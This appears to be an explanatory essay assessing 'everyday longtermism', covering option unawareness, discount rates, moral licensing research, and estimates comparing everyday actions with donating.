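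This matters because people usually consider only a handful of options. Suppose one option in 1,000 is a swamping option. A person who considers ten options has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a person who could consider 10,000 would almost certainly find several. Elmo might be able to change the course of the century with a particular remark to a particular guest on a particular evening, but this can't guide his choices because he has no idea what the remark is.

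Trammell replied that donors already know of a suitable option, since they can always give to a group that monitors asteroids. He thought a dollar given this way would do more than twice as much good in the long term as a dollar given to the best short-term charity does in the short term. Other commenters answered that most longtermists prefer to fund work on less predictable risks, where Thorstad's objections are stronger. Trammell seems right about unrestricted donations, and Thorstad had accepted in his talk that longtermism probably holds there. But this only gives Elmo a reason to buy cheaper wine and donate the difference, and doesn't help him decide what to talk about.

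Option unawareness also limits Cotton-Barratt's hope that ordinary people can find small, neglected opportunities that professionals would never search for. He and Thorstad could agree that such opportunities exist and that most people miss them. In his talk, Thorstad pointed out that an expensive search makes sense for preventing extinction, where the benefits could justify spending trillions of dollars, but not for a problem that would cost only billions to solve completely. For something as small as a dinner party, almost any search would take more effort than it is worth.

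A blueprint can help without a search if the opportunity has a visible sign, like the unchecked references in the school board example. The one remark that will matter in 2070 has no such sign. So a blueprint can help people find ways to improve the decision in front of them, but it is little help in identifying the few decisions with large effects on the distant future.

### Is fifty years enough?

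Cotton-Barratt's premise about indirect effects fifty or more years away doesn't require an astronomically large future. His view therefore depends less on guesses about trillions of future people, but the value at stake is also much smaller.

Suppose that 80 million teachers follow Bob's example, and that together they reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill eight billion people by one percentage point. In expectation, they save 80 million lives, or one each. Saving a life is valuable, but a donor can do it for several thousand dollars, and it isn't obviously better than teaching hundreds of children to read. If the disaster would also prevent 10,000 trillion future lives, each teacher's share rises to about 1.25 million lives. Unless the future is enormous, the indirect effects may be important but no larger than the direct ones.

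Fifty years is also a long time by the standards of the evidence. The studies of bombed cities found little lasting difference after about that long, and the studies of forecasting covered only 20 to 30 years. Cotton-Barratt guessed that everyday longtermism would have very limited influence on the next decade or two and would matter most for junctures more than fifty or a hundred years away, where its effects are hardest to predict.

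### Does anything beyond existential risk matter?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or something similarly bad and irreversible. Greaves and Tarsney asked whether people can do much for the far future besides reducing such risks from new technology. They thought the most promising alternatives were investing money for future philanthropists to spend and helping humanity settle space. They were very uncertain about attempts to improve moral values permanently. People have competed to do this for thousands of years, and it is unclear how a cultural improvement would last, whereas extinction is permanent.

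The web of virtue can improve the distant future by helping people avoid a particular catastrophe, even if it doesn't change values permanently. Greaves and Tarsney count better education and character among the indirect ways to reduce existential risk. But governments and charities already put great effort into goals like education because of the immediate benefits, so one more person may add little.

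Cotton-Barratt also suggested to Greaves and Tarsney an argument that nearly every choice matters for the far future. Economic growth, education and norms of tolerance all have some effect on the far future, and even breakfast affects growth, because a well-fed person works slightly better. If the future is vast enough, this tiny effect matters more than how good the breakfast tastes. Greaves and Tarsney called the argument "suggestive but inconclusive". Whether it succeeds depends on how much more good the best longtermist work does than the best work for people alive today. Their impression was that some longtermists put this ratio at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more.

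Cotton-Barratt's estimates show how much this ratio matters for Bob. He guessed that Bob's efforts would do about as much good as donating, for the same effort, once longtermists were spending between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greaves and Tarsney assume, for illustration, that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending and that current spending on existential risk is about $1 billion a year. On those assumptions, donating now does 100 to 1,000 times as much good as Bob's efforts. If donating is 10 times as good as the best help for people today, Bob's efforts do a hundredth to a tenth as much good as that help, but if donating is 10,000 times as good, they do 10 to 100 times as much. Cotton-Barratt called his figures "super crude", and he left out the benefit of practising longtermist judgement.

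### Small benefits at a small cost

Bob's lessons can be worthwhile without swamping everything else. Suppose Elmo's guests would get 10 units of enjoyment from talking about football, and 8 from talking about the future, which would also do 3 units of long-term good. Talking about the future is then better, by 11 units to 10, because of its long-term effects. It still isn't a swamping option, because those 3 units are less than the 10 from talking about football. Everyday options often differ only slightly in short-term value, so a modest long-term benefit can determine which is better.

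The same is true of blueprints. A driver who always wears a seat belt gains nothing from it on nearly every trip, but the habit takes so little effort that it is still a good one. This reply has limits, because a blueprint that guides thousands of small choices can't have a large expected value unless those choices together have some value. It works best for norms that need many followers. For example, politicians will notice if a million voters reward honesty, though one voter doing so changes very little.

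Much of Cotton-Barratt's advice may also be good for the present. Thorstad sets aside cases where the best option for the short term is also close to the best for the long term, which he said in his talk were really hard to assess in general. His objections therefore leave open whether teaching children to think clearly, or hiring people fairly, is about as good for the distant future as anything else a teacher or recruiter could do at work.

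## What difference would everyday longtermism make in practice?

Cotton-Barratt conceded that quite a bit of his advice was not specific to longtermism. He had approached the question as a longtermist because the motivation seemed particularly strong from that perspective, and he had thought about it less carefully from others. An outsider watching someone follow the advice might just see a decent person. One reader was happy with that, and thought that being kind and helpful was one of the best ways for an average person to support the effective altruism movement. This reader had seen a small crowd gather at an effective altruism conference to help volunteers carry heavy boxes.

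The reader who had asked what was distinctively longtermist about the post also proposed additions, including being more cooperative, having a good pitch for longtermism ready, and strengthening relationships with friends who might become highly influential. Cotton-Barratt basically liked them all, though he thought some versions could be bad.

The suggestion about influential friends is the most distinctive, but distinctive advice isn't always better. Suppose a woman has time to see one friend on Saturday, and must choose between one who has just come out of hospital and one who is a rising civil servant. If she picks the civil servant for the sake of the long-term future, she treats both friends badly. Cotton-Barratt's blueprint also includes being considerate, so following it would probably lead her to visit the friend who is ill, as ordinary decency would.

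Nobody knows what people in 2300 will want. In the forum discussion *is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making*, one contributor argued that we can still give them things almost anyone would need, such as a civilisation that hasn't collapsed and prosperity to use as they choose. People alive today need these things too, so we can expect some overlap between helping them and helping future people. Everyday longtermism would therefore mostly change what people emphasise. For example, a teacher with a spare lesson might spend it on how people change their minds instead of on test practice.

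### Why longtermists may act on near-term effects

Amanda Askell and Sven Neth give a more theoretical reason to expect overlap in "Longtermist Myopia", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). They discuss three reasons why a longtermist might act much like someone who cares mainly about the near future. Two are close to Thorstad's objections: an action's effects may wash out over time, and they become harder to predict further into the future.

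Their other reason is moral uncertainty. A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit's value falls with each year of delay. At 1% a year, a benefit 500 years away counts for about 0.7% as much as the same benefit today. There are many plausible arguments for a positive rate and fewer for a zero or negative one, so a person who is unsure should give some weight to a small positive rate.

This reason seems weaker than it looks. Someone evenly split between discount rates of 0% and 1% could average the two results, and would then count the distant benefit at about half its full value, which is still enormous. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a 2025 forum post, contains a different reply, that nearly everyone else discounts the future, so individual longtermists should act as if the rate were zero to bring society's overall rate down.

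The post's author had most sympathy with the point about prediction. Cotton-Barratt had in effect already accepted it, since he recommended proxy goals because people can't foresee the distant results of what they do. Cotton-Barratt, Askell and Neth could therefore agree that Bob, the primary school teacher, should attend to what happens in his classroom. They might still disagree about which classroom effects matter most.

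*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* says that longtermists mostly act like normal people. It argues that even the most typical longtermist work, reducing existential risk, doesn't need longtermism to justify it, because a catastrophe would also kill people alive today. Whether saving present lives is enough to justify the work depends on how much it costs to save each one. A commenter who had published estimates replied that $9,000 spent on existential risk might save one present person in expectation, while the same money spent on preventing malaria would save about two. Another commenter supposed that a $26 billion programme could cut the risk by one percentage point, which comes to $325 per life with eight billion people alive. The two disagree about how much risk a dollar removes, and there is little evidence to settle it.

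Even if longtermism rarely changes what people conclude they should do, it may change how hard they work at it. One commenter thought that longtermist writing had influenced most of the leading contributors to technical AI safety. Another expected the overlap between longtermists' priorities and other people's to last only until governments had taken the cheap precautions that everyone has reason to want, which might take a few decades. After that, longtermists would have to concentrate on aims that only they share.

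### What would a longtermist society do?

In another chapter of the volume, Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar asked what would happen if longtermism shaped a whole society. They defined a longtermist perspective as judging actions almost entirely by their expected effects on the far future. A strict longtermist, whether a state or a citizen, uses only this perspective, while a partial longtermist combines it with others. They thought it implausible that a state and all its citizens would be strict longtermists. A strict state might govern people with mixed views, or both the state and its citizens might be partial longtermists.

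Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar argued that even a strict longtermist society would spend heavily on people alive today. Hungry or unhappy people do less good work, including work that protects the future, and a state needs the support of citizens who don't share its outlook. They compared this to companies that give their staff good offices and food to raise profits.

The comparison also shows the limits of the argument, since a company has no such reason to feed people who will never work for it again. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar accepted that a longtermist state might conceivably decide not to fund palliative care or long retirements. Strict longtermism would then clearly conflict with ordinary decency, and the commonsense half of Cotton-Barratt's everyday advice would matter a great deal. His reasons for that half could support funding a hospice, because people would rightly distrust a movement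 that abandoned the dying. But this still justifies caring for a dying man by its usefulness to others, which most people would think is the wrong reason.

Hadshar has since become less confident in the argument. In a comment on the chapter, Hadshar reported being more worried that AI could make human work unnecessary, which would greatly weaken a state's reason to keep people healthy and content. Hadshar also said that people's present experiences matter in themselves, and that the chapter was meant only to show that strict longtermists should still care about the near term, not to endorse their view.

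Officials in a strict state would also have to judge their success by measures available now, because they couldn't observe the results for centuries. A critic of the chapter compared them to Soviet planners, who rewarded factories for the weight of what they made and got heavy, useless goods. Everyday longtermists face the same difficulty, but a teacher with a mistaken idea of good judgement misleads one class at a time, and other teachers can disagree.

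### Could small good acts displace better ones?

A reader who liked Cotton-Barratt's post overall raised the main objection in the comments. The reader thought that the five examples did some good, but probably much less than other things ordinary people could do, and that recommending them could have three bad effects.

- People might spend time and energy on them that they would otherwise have spent on something better.
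- The public might come to see longtermism as the movement that recommends such things. It would then steer fewer newcomers towards more valuable work, and might put off talented people who want something more ambitious.
- People might feel that they had done their share and stop there.

The reader thought this more likely because the examples are easy, close to what people already do, and tend to make them feel virtuous. The reader's main alternative was donating more, and more effectively. The reader thought that in a world with five million longtermists, a typical teacher would do more good by putting a bit of extra effort into donating than into shaping how pupils think.

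Cotton-Barratt gave two replies, which he admitted were somewhat in tension. He first said that any guidance for everyday situations has to cover actions that aren't the best thing a person could be doing. He compared it to the tips effective altruists exchange on doing a week's grocery shopping efficiently, which are useful in themselves and also give people practice in thinking about efficiency. He then said he wasn't sure the examples were much less valuable than the alternatives. His gut feeling was that they would be competitive uses of time once there were tens of millions of longtermists, at least for people who weren't reorganising their whole lives around longtermism. He added that longtermists should be open about it when such actions fall far short of the best ones.

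The reader didn't accept the comparison with shopping, because an hour saved at the supermarket can go to more important work, while Elmo's dinner party doesn't free up any time. But the reader also admitted to having partly misread the post, which was about how anyone should handle everyday situations, perhaps alongside more effective work, and not about the best thing an ordinary person can do. This answers much of the worry about lost time, since Bob has to teach his class anyway and praising a child for admitting a mistake takes ten seconds.

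It doesn't answer the worry about the movement's reputation. Another reader drew a comparison with environmentalism, where avoiding unnecessary intercontinental flights helps noticeably but unplugging an idle phone charger makes a negligible difference. Someone who hears both pieces of advice with equal emphasis may remember only the one about the charger. This reader suggested sorting everyday longtermist actions into those that seem beneficial, those that hardly matter and those whose effects are hard to measure. Cotton-Barratt's post doesn't rank its five examples.

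### Do people stop after one good deed?

Psychologists call the third worry moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave worse afterwards. The reader recalled some evidence of this from climate change research, but wasn't sure whether it was a single study or a settled finding.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average licensing effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from those who had just done or recalled a good deed, and another from those who hadn't, an effect of this size means the second person would behave better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no licensing.

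Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which makes an average like this too high. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this with two methods, one of which reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, or about zero. The effect is therefore probably small and may not exist. These experiments mostly measured a second choice soon after the first, so they can't show whether a teacher who has tried to teach good judgement for ten years gives less to charity. The worry is reasonable, but this evidence supports it only weakly.

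### When would the examples rival donating?

Cotton-Barratt estimated, for Alice, Clara and Diya as for Bob, how much longtermists would have to be spending each year before each example did as much good as donating, for the same effort. The logic is that donors fund the best projects first, so an extra dollar does less good as total spending rises. At some level of spending, donating does no more good than Clara would do by putting the same effort into improving how her team works. The lower that level is, the more valuable her efforts are.

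To compare the examples, suppose again that the value of an extra dollar halves whenever total spending doubles. The first column of figures below gives Cotton-Barratt's estimates. The other two use this assumption to show how much good each person's efforts do compared with donating.

| | Spending at which it rivals donating | If spending is $1 billion a year | If spending is $30 billion a year |
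|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, manager | $1–10 billion | 10–100% as good | 3–30 times as good |
| Diya, journalist | $10–100 billion | 1–10% as good | 30% to 3 times as good |
| Alice, voter, and Bob, teacher | $100 billion–$1 trillion | 0.1–1% as good | 3–30% as good |

On this assumption, Clara's efforts are worth about 100 times as much as Alice's, although the ranges allow anything from 10 to 1,000 times. The ratio also depends on how quickly returns fall, and would be about 10 if the value of a dollar fell only with the square root of spending. Cotton-Barratt didn't estimate the value of Elmo's efforts. Elmo's dinner parties partly aim to win support for longtermism, so they lose value as spending grows, just as donations do.

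Greaves and Tarsney use a rough figure for spending on existential risk, which isn't quite the same as longtermist spending. If one accepts that figure, the $1 billion column is close to the present situation. Clara might then already be doing as much good as a donor, but the others fall far short.

The $30 billion column represents a much larger movement. A commenter assumed that people in rich countries earn about $30,000 a year and give away 10%. Ten million of them would give $30 billion, and it would take about 33 million to reach the $100 billion at which what Alice and Bob do might begin to rival donating. This roughly fits Cotton-Barratt's gut feeling, which was tens of millions of longtermists. The commenter doubted that donors would run out of targeted projects soon, since climate change alone could easily absorb $1 trillion a year.

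The estimates also support the reader who preferred donating. Five million longtermists giving at the same rate would provide $15 billion a year, and Bob's efforts would then be 1.5% to 15% as good as donating. Effort that could have earned $1,000 for charity would do as much good as a donation of $15 to $150. If Bob normally gives $3,000 a year and his efforts at school led him to give 5% less, the $150 reduction would cancel even the highest estimate of the benefit. So a licensing effect too small for most experiments to detect could still matter.

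These activities could also improve people's giving. Cotton-Barratt saw them as a complement to donating, because they also give people practice in longtermist judgement. If practice led Bob to give 5% more, or to choose better charities, it could be worth more than the lessons themselves. The case for Bob's lessons therefore depends heavily on how everyday practice affects people's larger decisions, which nobody seems to have measured. A commenter suggested studying how moral beliefs and habits spread through networks of friends, as researchers have done for happiness. That would help estimate how many people Bob's pupils go on to influence, which is also unknown.

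Greaves and Tarsney make the same issue part of their definition of expansive longtermism, which holds that far-future effects would still determine the value of nearly all choices over the coming decades, even after substantial investment in longtermist priorities. Cotton-Barratt's figures fit only part of this. They imply that ordinary choices become more important relative to donations as spending grows, but only because donations do less good while Alice's vote does the same amount.

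### Hand-washing as a model

Members of a fellowship group who had discussed Cotton-Barratt's question tried to make his advice more concrete in a follow-up post, *Everyday Longtermism in Practice*. They took hand-washing as their model of a good norm. It has a clear trigger, using the toilet. It helps society avoid disease, which they thought was unambiguously good for the long term in expectation. And most people roughly understand why it works.

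They proposed describing possible norms through short imagined scenes and asking what would happen if everyone adopted the norms. In one scene, Frankie manages an office of about 50 people and hears of a possible pandemic. The authorities aren't very concerned, but she emails her colleagues to suggest cheap precautions, such as handing out masks and reminding people to stay at home when ill. This comes close to the model because the alert is a clear trigger, the reasons are easy to explain, and the office loses very little if the pandemic never arrives.

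In another scene, Dylan is offered a job building automated camera monitoring for the police. He looks for criticism of this kind of work and weighs the likely consequences. He concludes it will most likely do good, but turns the job down because it could plausibly lead to abuse and breaches of privacy. Looking for criticism first is a good habit that almost anyone could adopt. The refusal is harder to recommend as a norm. If every careful engineer refused, the police might hire careless ones, and the cameras would be more open to abuse.

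One commenter welcomed the method but thought it at least unclear whether some of the examples were good ideas. They also asked for more discussion of how much each norm would achieve if everyone followed it, arguing that longtermists shouldn't spend much attention promoting norms that are good but not very important. The norm in another of the scenes, in which Eve summarises an article before sharing it online, could easily be too minor to deserve much attention.

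Hand-washing is also unusually easy to test and justify. Doctors can count infections and see within weeks whether it works, and people have good reason to do it even if they care nothing for the distant future. Bob can't check his results this way. The comparison is most useful for showing that a habit needs a clear trigger. With one, "encourage clear thinking" would become something like "when a pupil changes her mind for a good reason, tell the class why that was good".

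### How soon would it have to work?

Cotton-Barratt expected everyday longtermism to matter mainly for critical junctures at least fifty years away, so its value depends on how likely such late junctures are. If there is a 30% chance that the critical junctures are that far off, and everyday longtermism does almost nothing for earlier ones, it is worth about 30% of what a convinced patient longtermist would think. The delay matters more in Bob's example than in Clara's, because his pupils need decades to reach positions of influence, while the managers who hear her speak at a conference could change how they work next month.

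The arrival of AI that can do most human work is one candidate for an early juncture. If it comes within the next decade or two, a nine-year-old in Bob's class today will be at most 29, which is probably too young to have much say over how it goes. Cotton-Barratt expected everyday longtermism to achieve little in that time, so if this is also the juncture that matters most, the case for working directly on the problem is much stronger. But people may still face important choices after AI can do their work, and Bob's pupils could be among those who make them.
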